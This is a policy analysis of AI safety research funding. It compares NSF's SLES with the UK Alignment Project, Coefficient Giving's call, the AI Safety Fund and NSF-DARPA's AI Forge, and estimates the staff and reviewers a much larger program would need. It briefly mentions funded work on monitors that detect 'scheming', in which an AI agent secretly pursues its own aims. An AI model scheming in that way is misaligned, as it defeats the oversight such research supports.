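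A call devoted to alignment can still attract the kind of project that skeptics worried about in 2022. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford won a grant to test a training method that Silverstein had helped develop. They hope the method will make training results easier to predict and steer, which could be useful for safety. But they will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, so the project could advance capabilities too.

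### Two calls with private money

Two years after its grant to NSF, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, held its own call for technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, eight times what it had given NSF, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. It drew up the list of topics with technical advisers. Grants could range from credits for using a model to funding for a new research organization, and it welcomed applications from people who had "barely thought about" the topics.

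Applicants to Open Philanthropy's call could choose among 21 research areas and first sent a 300-word expression of interest, according to the call's announcement on an online forum, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*. This short first stage partly answers the objection that a foundation's small staff can evaluate only a limited number of projects. At 500 words a page, a 15-page SLES proposal is as long as 25 of these expressions of interest, although staff would still have had to study the promising ones in more detail.

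The announcement described the call as "partly an experiment to understand the demand for funding". Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published the number of applicants or grants, so outsiders can't learn much from the experiment. These are probably the most useful missing figures for judging SLES, because they would show what the same donor found when it looked for projects itself.

There is also little public evidence of how long the decisions took. Granted AI reproduces a university notice from September 2, 2025, reporting that the computer scientist Huan Sun had won two grants under the call. Applications had closed 140 days earlier, on April 15. Universities often publish such news late, so Sun may have heard much sooner, and one professor's grants can't show how long most applicants waited.

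The AI Safety Fund is a smaller program, set up in late 2023 with just over $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, and from donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, a later group of 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, received just over $5 million in total. The first round of SLES also funded 11 projects, but each received about twice as much.

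The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation, and synthetic content. It issued the calls, apparently in late 2024, and announced the winners after June 2025, at least five months later. The Frontier Model Forum describes the review as "rigorous" but does not say who carried it out.

Private programs can be disrupted too. The Meridian Institute, which first managed the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and said the remaining money would now go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems. This was far less disruptive than NSF's mass cancellation of grants that year.

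### AI Forge, NSF's route in 2026

NSF and DARPA launched AI Forge on June 1, 2026. Before the launch, AI companies and officials from defense and intelligence agencies, who might use the results, helped them settle on 15 research challenges. In SLES, NSF had asked researchers to choose a system and a safety property themselves.

As a first step, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities what they could do and gave them three weeks to respond in up to eight pages. Each university could send only one response, authorized by its vice president for research, provost or someone of similar rank, and DARPA would not read responses from individual professors. DARPA asked whether the university had ever signed a government-related subcontract within 30 days of being selected. It also told universities unwilling to share their intellectual property not to respond.

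This rule meant universities had to collect and combine their professors' ideas first. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* told researchers to identify themselves by June 16, six days before the national deadline. DARPA received nearly 130 responses. The program used them to build a list of interested universities, not as applications for funding.

The funding competition came next. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that runs the program's online platform, describes the procedure:

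1. A university joins the program's forum.
2. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the competition, posts the solicitation to the forum's members.
3. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. It also sends researchers' CVs, an estimate of the resources required and a letter of endorsement from its administration.
4. The program's Governing Council selects some of the teams for a "Pitch Day".
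5. Those teams present their projects, preferably in person and at their own expense, and the council chooses the winners.
6. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The team has 12 months to do the research and then demonstrates the results to the council.

NSF is one of 13 government sponsors. Another is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards agency, and the other 11 are military or intelligence bodies. The forum that is meant to fund and manage the projects also includes companies and universities, and GovSignals does not say who sits on the council. With so many partners, NSF probably has less control over which projects are chosen than it had in SLES. The published steps do not include a panel of outside academics, although GovSignals mentions a "technical review" without explaining who conducts it.

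#### Money and eligibility

In June, DARPA had discussed projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more, but AI Forge's first competition set a limit of $1.5 million, including overhead. SLES projects had the same maximum, but an AI Forge team can spend the money in one year instead of four. AI Forge also leaves cloud computing out of the main budget, and teams can request credits for using the leading companies' models. This could make a big difference to language-model research, which an SLES budget could support only on a modest scale. AI Forge is also within reach of an ordinary university team, unlike NSF's much larger X-Labs.

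Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. The principal investigator (PI) must spend at least 20% of their time on it, and only citizens and permanent residents can be PIs or co-PIs. Someone on an H-1B work visa can serve as a technical lead, but foreign participants have to submit extra forms and get approval before the pitch stage. Permanent residents have to file these forms too.

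AI Forge's limit of one abstract per university is much stricter than anything in SLES. The University of Pennsylvania led two winning projects in the first SLES round, and the University of Illinois probably led two in the second. Under the AI Forge rule, each university would have had to choose one before any outside expert had seen either. The rule keeps the council from receiving too many applications, but it gives a lot of power to university administrators, who may prefer a well-known laboratory to a young professor with an odd idea. Researchers can partly get around the limit by joining any number of other universities' teams as co-PIs.

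AI Forge plans a new competition about every six months, and unsuccessful teams can revise their ideas and try again. However, the program also revises its challenges every six months, so a team's subject may no longer be among them.

#### Where AI Forge stands

AI Forge has no publicly announced awards. NSF and its partners had closed the first competition by late August 2026, when GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions and no active projects. In late October, DARPA's program page listed no awards.

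By November 25, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for a second competition, down from 15 in the first. The research areas now included AI assurance as well as interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The page still gave October 23, a month earlier, as the date when the next schedule would appear, and it listed no winners from the first competition. The council may have chosen winners but still been negotiating their contracts, and a page that out of date could also have omitted an announcement.

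### The figures side by side

| Program | Money | Applications | Awards | Time to decision | Who judged | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES, first round (2023) | $10.9 million awarded | Not published; probably 40–80 projects | 11 projects | 158 days from deadline to announcement | Outside experts advised, NSF decided | US universities and some US nonprofits |
| Alignment Project, first round (2025) | £27 million in total support; amount for this round not published | More than 800 | 60 | 56–70 days from deadline, as planned; actual time not published | Institute staff, expert reviewers and a moderation board | Universities, companies, nonprofits and independent teams worldwide |
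| Coefficient Giving's call (2025) | About $40 million planned; amount awarded not published | Not published | Not published | Not published; at most 140 days for one professor's two grants | Not described in the announcement | Experts and newcomers, including new organizations; full rules not given here |
| AI Safety Fund, later group | Just over $5 million awarded | More than 100 | 11 | Not published; at least five months from call to announcement | Not published | Full rules not published with the awards; winners include universities, companies and nonprofits |
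| AI Forge, first competition (2026) | Up to $1.5 million per project; total not published | Not published; nearly 130 universities answered the earlier request | None announced by November 25, 2026 | No decision announced about three months after closing | Governing Council; members not listed | US universities and military academies |

### Is there more demand than SLES could fund?

The Alignment Project's 800 applications are weak evidence that demand for SLES grants far exceeded the nine awards a year that NSF planned. An expression of interest takes much less work than a 15-page proposal, and many of the applicants were abroad or worked for organizations that SLES excluded.

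The Alignment Project's average grant was at most £450,000, or about $585,000 at $1.30 to the pound. SLES had $10 million a year, enough for about 17 projects of that size. If applicants eligible for SLES did as well as everyone else, they would have had to submit about 28% of the 800 applications to win 17 grants. If every shortlisted project deserved funding, about 17% would have been enough.

The institute's announcement does not break down the applications by country. Two of the three projects it describes in detail have leaders at American universities, but the institute chose those examples to show the range of its winners, so they are weak evidence about the applicants as a whole. Eligible American teams could plausibly have used all of SLES's yearly budget for good alignment projects in 2025. It is much less clear that they could have used several times that amount, or even the yearly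 budget in 2023.

The AI Safety Fund rejected about 90 proposals. Some of those might have suited SLES, but biosecurity and cybersecurity were among the fund's main subjects, and SLES excluded much security research. The same teams may also have applied to several funders, so adding the applications together could count some projects twice. For AI Forge, 130 universities filled in a form, which is evidence of interest in government money for AI research but not of how many good projects those universities have.

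### Is selection by staff faster?

The Alignment Project planned to take 98 to 112 days from opening its call to deciding which projects to fund. SLES took 246 days from posting its solicitation to announcing the awards. Part of the difference is that the Alignment Project gave applicants six weeks to apply, while SLES gave them almost thirteen. The SLES figure also probably includes a month or two between NSF's program officers choosing the winners and the agency announcing them.

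The institute may also have missed its dates. Its website refers to grants awarded "in 2025". If that is accurate, it decided within 112 days of the deadline. NSF's officers probably took three to four months, so the institute could have been only slightly faster, with more than ten times as many applications.

Short timetables are normal for the UK AI Security Institute. For another fund, which opened in March 2025, it planned to shortlist applicants within two to four weeks, allow about two weeks for the full application, and decide within another four weeks. The total of eight to ten weeks is almost the same as for the Alignment Project.

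In this system, staff do the first round of selection, but outside experts still review the full proposals. The time saved probably comes from rejecting most applicants early and from having staff who already know the subject. NSF could adopt early rejection fairly easily, but it would have more trouble providing staff who know the subject now that it has fewer rotators.

AI Forge provides no evidence so far that dropping academic panels speeds up decisions. About three months after the first competition closed, it had not announced a winner, though it could still decide in less than the 158 days that SLES took.

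### Independence, openness and breadth

Professors may worry about who pays for their research and who can influence the choice of projects. AI companies help fund both the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund, and an association of those companies now manages the AI Safety Fund. DARPA warned universities that representatives of AI companies might see their responses to its June request. Companies know which problems come up in practice, and their models and computers are useful to researchers. But a researcher who wants to show that a company's model is unsafe has good reason to want a funder that doesn't depend on that company.

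The AI Safety Fund funded Apollo Research to build monitors that detect "scheming", in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own aims. Company money therefore doesn't rule out research on subjects that are awkward for the companies. Still, companies may find it easier to support a project that builds a tool for them than one that criticizes how they use their models.

SLES gave the donors no vote and relied on outside reviewers. The Alignment Project is a compromise that combines staff selection with expert review. Its weakness is that the institute's staff help write the applications the institute then judges. A staff sponsor who has worked with a team for a month will probably want it to win, even if the reviewers don't know the team.

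The British institute has been more open than NSF about its results. It published the number of applications, the size of the shortlist and a list of winners, without naming unsuccessful applicants. AI Forge is less open than SLES about its solicitation, which Riverside Research posts to forum members rather than to the public.

SLES covered a broad range of subjects but restricted who could apply. It funded many projects on physical systems, few of which would have fitted the Alignment Project. Only four of the 11 winners from the AI Safety Fund's later group were universities, and one of those, the University of Toronto, could not have applied to SLES. Companies such as Nemesys Insights could not have applied either.

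AI Forge covers security research that SLES left out, but it restricts the nationality of project leaders and funds them for only a year. A professor can test an idea or build a prototype in that time, but recruiting a doctoral student into AI safety is harder because the student needs several years of support.

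## A calculation for a program ten times larger

With $100 million a year instead of $10 million, a program like SLES would need about 101 projects worth funding every year and five full-time program officers. The extra work would be small for NSF as a whole. But the program would probably run short of good proposals well before it reached $100 million, and a version devoted to alignment would run short of specialist reviewers at about $14 million.

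### The basic calculation

1. Awards: the 11 first-round projects received $0.99 million each on average, so $100 million pays for 101.
2. Competing projects: at a 20% funding rate, 101 ÷ 0.2 = 505.
3. Reviews: at three per project, NSF's minimum in 2023, 505 × 3 = 1,515.
4. Reviewers: at eight reviews each, 1,515 ÷ 8 = 189.
5. Panels: at 15 projects per panel, 505 ÷ 15 = 34.
6. Staff time: the estimate for SLES came to 260 fixed hours per round, about 9.2 hours per competing project (with three reviews) and 41 per award.

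260 + (505 × 9.2) + (101 × 41) = 9,047 hours

That is five working years of 1,800 hours each. The total includes managing the awards until they end, so NSF would need only about three officers in the first year and five once several years of awards overlapped.

Paying 189 panelists $200 a day for a two-day virtual meeting costs about $76,000. Running the agency costs more. According to NSF, its operating account in fiscal 2025 was $448 million out of a total of $8.8 billion, or 5%. At that rate, a $100 million program would cost about $5 million a year to run, including its share of buildings and computers.

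NSF receives more than 40,000 proposals a year, so 505 more would add about 1%. The percentage increase would be larger for the staff handling them. CISE received 6,466 proposals in fiscal 2022, according to OMB, the White House budget office, so it would see an 8% increase. A division the size of Littman's would see a 24% increase.

### Changing one number at a time

| Change | Competing projects | Reviews | Reviewers | Full-time officers |
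|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 505 | 1,515 | 189 | 5.0 |
| Funding rate of 30% | 337 | 1,011 | 126 | 4.2 |
| Funding rate of 14.9% | 678 | 2,034 | 254 | 5.9 |
| Funding rate of 10% | 1,010 | 3,030 | 379 | 7.6 |
| Average award of $577,000 | 865 | 2,595 | 324 | 8.5 |
| Average award of $1.5 million | 335 | 1,005 | 126 | 3.4 |
| 4.2 reviews per project | 505 | 2,121 | 265 | 5.1 |
| Two reviews per project | 505 | 1,010 | 126 | 5.0 |
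| 50% more applicants, same number of awards | 758 | 2,274 | 284 | 6.3 |
| Twice the staff time per competing project | 505 | 1,515 | 189 | 7.6 |

The average NSF research grant in 2025 was about $577,000, or $192,400 a year for three years. CISE's core programs made awards of about that size in 2023, when NSF offered $280 million for 400 to 600 awards, or $467,000 to $700,000 each. A larger safety program that used ordinary CISE grants instead of SLES's larger ones would need 70% more staff.

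Asking for fewer reviews mainly saves time for reviewers. Program officers save very little, because they still have to read each proposal, defend the decision and manage the award for years.

### NSF in 2023 and in 2026

The next table keeps the 505 projects and changes only the agency. It assumes, as before, that NSF had 500 program officers in 2023 and has 325 now.

| | 2023, CISE's usual 4.2 reviews | 2026, two outside reviews | 2026, one outside and one staff review |
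|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviews | 2,121 | 1,010 | 505 |
| Outside reviewers | 265 | 126 | 63 |
| Full-time officers | 5.1 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Share of all program officers | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

With one outside review per project, NSF would need less than a quarter as many outside reviewers as in 2023, but its own staff would have to write 505 reviews. At seven hours each, those reviews would take 3,535 hours, some of which program officers already spend reading the proposals. This is a poor tradeoff in 2026, because program officers are already overstretched.

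The rules may permit even less outside review. The explanation in NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) allows one of the two reviews to come from staff. But the new rule printed below it requires at least two reviewers and allows reviews to be "conducted internally by NSF staff", without limiting internal reviews to one. The memo to staff is clearer and allows only one internal review. Individual directorates can be stricter, and FASEB reports that biology still requires two outside reviews.

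NSF's lower funding rate could offset most of the reduction in reviews. If a new program funded 14% of its applicants, roughly the projected rate for NSF as a whole in 2026, it would have to review 721 projects to make 101 awards. With two outside reviews per project, it would need 1,442 reviews, almost as many as the 1,515 in the basic calculation.

### Which limit comes first?

The basic calculation assumes that 505 teams will apply and that enough people can judge their proposals. The table below estimates the yearly budget at which each resource would run out.

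| Limit | Program as broad as SLES | Program devoted to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals | $14–42 million at 2023 demand | $30 million |
| Reviewers | $50 million | $14 million |
| Staff, if four officers each give a quarter of their time | $18 million | $18 million |

#### Proposals

The first SLES round probably drew 40 to 80 projects, so 60 is a reasonable middle figure. In the earlier examples, either 12 or 35 of every 50 projects were worth funding. At those rates, 14 to 42 of the 60 would be worth funding, at a cost of about $14 million to $42 million. Even if NSF had funded all 60, it could not have made 101 awards.

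A bigger budget would attract more applicants, but NSF could not fill a larger program from its rejected proposals alone. In 2021 it declined nearly 1,500 highly rated proposals, which had asked for $1.7 billion, according to Rissi. If CISE's share of these matched its share of all proposals, it turned down about 250. To fill 101 awards, two in five of those would have to be about AI safety, which is very unlikely. Most of the new projects would have to come from researchers who had not yet written a safety proposal.

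Britain's Alignment Project shortlisted 101 teams from applicants in 42 countries. An SLES ten times larger would need that many fundable projects every year from the US alone. It could also draw projects from robotics and verification, but the donors had less reason to fund those subjects.

The number of specialists would limit an alignment program more firmly. By the earlier estimate, the US has about 300 experienced specialists. Even if all of them applied, with two on each team and one proposal per person, they would form only 150 teams. At a 20% funding rate, 30 teams would receive awards, for a total of $30 million a year.

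#### Reviewers

A broad program could use the roughly 540 CISE reviewers who, by the earlier guess, work in verification, control or robotics. Suppose each competing project includes one of them and a third of the others agree to review. If P is the number of projects, NSF has just enough reviewers when:

(540 − P) ÷ 3 = 3P ÷ 8

P is then 254, which supports 51 awards and a budget of $50 million. The figure of 540 was a deliberately low guess. If the true number is twice that, NSF would have just enough reviewers for a $100 million budget.

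In the earlier example, an alignment program ran short of reviewers at just under 70 projects. That is 14 awards and $14 million a year, so such a program could hardly be larger than SLES. Recruiting specialists abroad would raise the limit to about $20 million a year.

Cutting the specialist reviews of each project from two to one would raise the figure only from $14 million to $16 million, and dropping the deadline would help more.

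#### Staff

Four program officers who each gave a quarter of their time would together have 1,800 hours a year. After the fixed 260 hours, the remaining time would be enough for about 18 awards and the competition to choose them. If all four worked on the program full time, they could handle about $79 million a year.

In 2023, a broad program would probably have run out of good proposals first, and an alignment program would have run out of reviewers. In 2026, either could run out of staff sooner, because few program officers can spare a quarter of their time. But the staff shortage is the easiest to fix with money, because NSF can hire five people much faster than universities can train 300 alignment researchers.

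### Fewer, larger projects

If NSF raised the average award to $3 million, $100 million would fund 33 awards. At the same funding rate, 167 teams would compete, and handling their proposals would require about 500 reviews and fewer than two full-time program officers. Over four years, each team would have $750,000 a year, enough to hire research engineers and pay for substantial computing for language-model projects.

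The program would also recruit only a third as many project leaders, which would weaken the best argument for using NSF. A newcomer with a promising idea and two students does not need $3 million and would probably lose to a large established group. NSF could reserve perhaps $20 million for 40 small awards of $500,000, though running the extra competition would take up much of the staff time that the larger awards had saved.

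With $100 million, NSF could fund five centers at $20 million each, the top of the range for the 2023 AI Institutes. That would be a big commitment for the agency, which says it requested almost $200 million for all its centers in fiscal 2027. A center can keep engineers and computers for years and share them among many projects. It can also choose small projects itself, which reduces the work for NSF's program officers.

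But centers do not solve the shortage of specialists, because each center needs so many. If 25 teams competed for five centers and each team included 12 specialists, the teams would need all 300. NSF could reduce the problem by screening short preliminary proposals before teams recruited all their members.

Funding a few large centers also concentrates the risk. If one of five safety centers had been at Harvard in 2025, a single decision to cut the university's federal funding could have stopped a fifth of the program. A bad research plan at one center could waste the same share less visibly.

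### What the law allows a donor to pay for

Under the U.S. Code's *General authority of Foundation*, NSF may accept donated money only if the donor attaches no restriction beyond its use for one or more of the agency's general purposes. Since 2007, Congress has made an exception for prize competitions in basic research. A donor could therefore restrict a gift to a prize for, say, the best method of detecting deception in language models. But a prize usually pays for finished work, so it does not help a professor who needs three years of salary for a student.

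The rule seems to conflict with SLES, because its donors wanted their money spent on AI safety. Most likely, NSF and the donors first agreed on a solicitation, and the donors then made a legally unrestricted gift. NSF also described its corporate money for the AI Institutes as unrestricted donations. The agreement behind SLES does not appear to be public, so it could contain terms that are not in the solicitation.

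If that explanation is right, the donors had NSF's promise and its published solicitation, but probably little legal power to get the money back if the agency changed its plans. They could accept that risk for $5 million. For a much larger sum, a donor should pay year by year, or give the money directly to the winners as Amazon and the Simons Foundation did.

NSF decides case by case whether to accept a donation, and it generally refuses money from anyone who does business with the agency or hopes to. This rule should not be a problem for a grantmaking foundation. It might be one for AI companies that want NSF contracts, although the agency did accept money from Intel.

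#### How large a gift would be

NSF's *FY 2025 Budget Request to Congress* records $27.7 million in donations for fiscal 2023, close to the $28.3 million NSF recorded for 2018. If donors paid for a quarter of the larger program, as they apparently did with SLES, their $25 million a year would nearly double the 2023 total. If they paid for all of it, they would give 3.6 times as much as all of NSF's donors gave in 2023.

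The $40 million in donations that NSF budgets for each year is a forecast and does not appear to be a legal limit. OpenOMB's *Donations*, a public copy of the budget office's approvals for the account, describes the account's spending authority as "indefinite". The budget office would still have to approve a larger figure before NSF could spend the extra money.

NSF's own share could be harder to fund. If NSF paid the other $75 million, that would be 8% of CISE's planned 2025 budget of $933 million, but 22% of the $346 million the administration requested for CISE in 2027.

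### Adding safety money to the core programs

A donor and NSF could put the $100 million into CISE's ordinary programs and use it to fund safety proposals submitted to them. In 2023, this would have increased the $280 million for the core programs by 36%. It would have paid for 143 to 214 projects at those programs' usual award sizes.

An advantage of this approach is that panels already meet and researchers already know how to apply. NSF also accepted small projects at any time of year in the core solicitation that opened in 2024, which would relieve the shortage of reviewers in the alignment example.

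NSF has since archived that solicitation. Adding $100 million to an average-sized notice from August 2026 would increase its budget by 80%, which program officers could hardly treat as a small supplement for a few safety projects.

The donor would also have more trouble telling what the money changed. CISE made 1,780 awards in fiscal 2022, according to OMB. To spend the extra $100 million, CISE would have to label the equivalent of 8% to 12% of those awards as safety research. Some of those projects would already exist under other names, and officers short of money would have good reason to pay for them with the donor's money. The donor could require NSF to report how much safety research it funded before the gift and to maintain that level, but the rule against restricted gifts might make this condition hard to enforce.

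Finding expert reviewers is also a problem. A panel that reads 15 computer science proposals may see only one about deceptive models, and perhaps none of the panelists will know the subject. In its 2027 budget request, NSF proposes trials of "Golden Tickets". In other funders' programs, these let one reviewer secure funding for a project that the rest of the panel would reject. A specialist could use such a ticket to fund an unusual alignment project, but NSF would still have to find a specialist for the panel.

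### A standing program with donor-paid staff

A program that ran every year would let professors plan. A rejected team could revise its proposal, and a student could start a doctorate with some hope of a second grant. NSF would negotiate the partnership once and could keep program officers who had learned the field. At $100 million a year, the program would soon have about 330 projects running at once.

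A program ten times larger would need different eligibility rules. SLES limited each senior researcher to two awards over the life of the program. If each winning team had three senior researchers, ten yearly rounds would fill 3,030 places on those teams, so at least 1,515 different people would have to win. The US has far fewer alignment specialists than that. NSF could replace the lifetime limit with a limit on how many awards a person holds at once.

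The law appears to let NSF pay for administration out of gifts. A section of the U.S. Code authorizes NSF to use donated funds and to spend what it needs to carry out its work, and does not ban using gifts for salaries. NSF has already used donations for administration, but only in tiny amounts. OpenOMB lists a required cut of $153, equal to 5.7% of the administrative spending from non-foreign donations in 2023, which implies spending of about $2,700.

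If an officer costs $250,000 a year with benefits and office expenses, five would cost $1.25 million. That is 5% of a $25 million gift, and probably a better use of the money than one more research project. It would be far beyond anything in the 2023 account. NSF does not appear to have published a policy on paying program officers from a partner's gift, so a donor should ask for a written legal opinion before relying on this plan.

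NSF may also accept unpaid workers and cover their travel and living costs. A university could keep paying an alignment researcher who spent a year at the agency. This would get around the shortage of salaries, but the limits on what a temporary worker may decide would still apply.

A donor that paid for staff would have a different kind of influence from one that paid for research. An officer whose job depends on one foundation may hesitate to reject that foundation's favorite approach. NSF could reduce this risk by choosing the officers without the donor's involvement and guaranteeing their jobs for a fixed term. It could also have someone paid from its regular budget make the final funding decisions.

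The donor might also pay for people NSF would have hired anyway. FASEB reports that Cheatham intended to restore staffing to the level the 2026 budget supports. The donation would add capacity only if NSF created the five posts in addition to those it already planned to fill.

If the donor left, NSF would still have to oversee existing projects for up to four years. Overseeing one year's 101 awards takes about 3,300 hours of staff time, or $460,000 at the assumed salary cost. NSF could ask for that money when it makes the awards. Then, if the donor left, new competitions would end but hundreds of existing projects would still be supervised.
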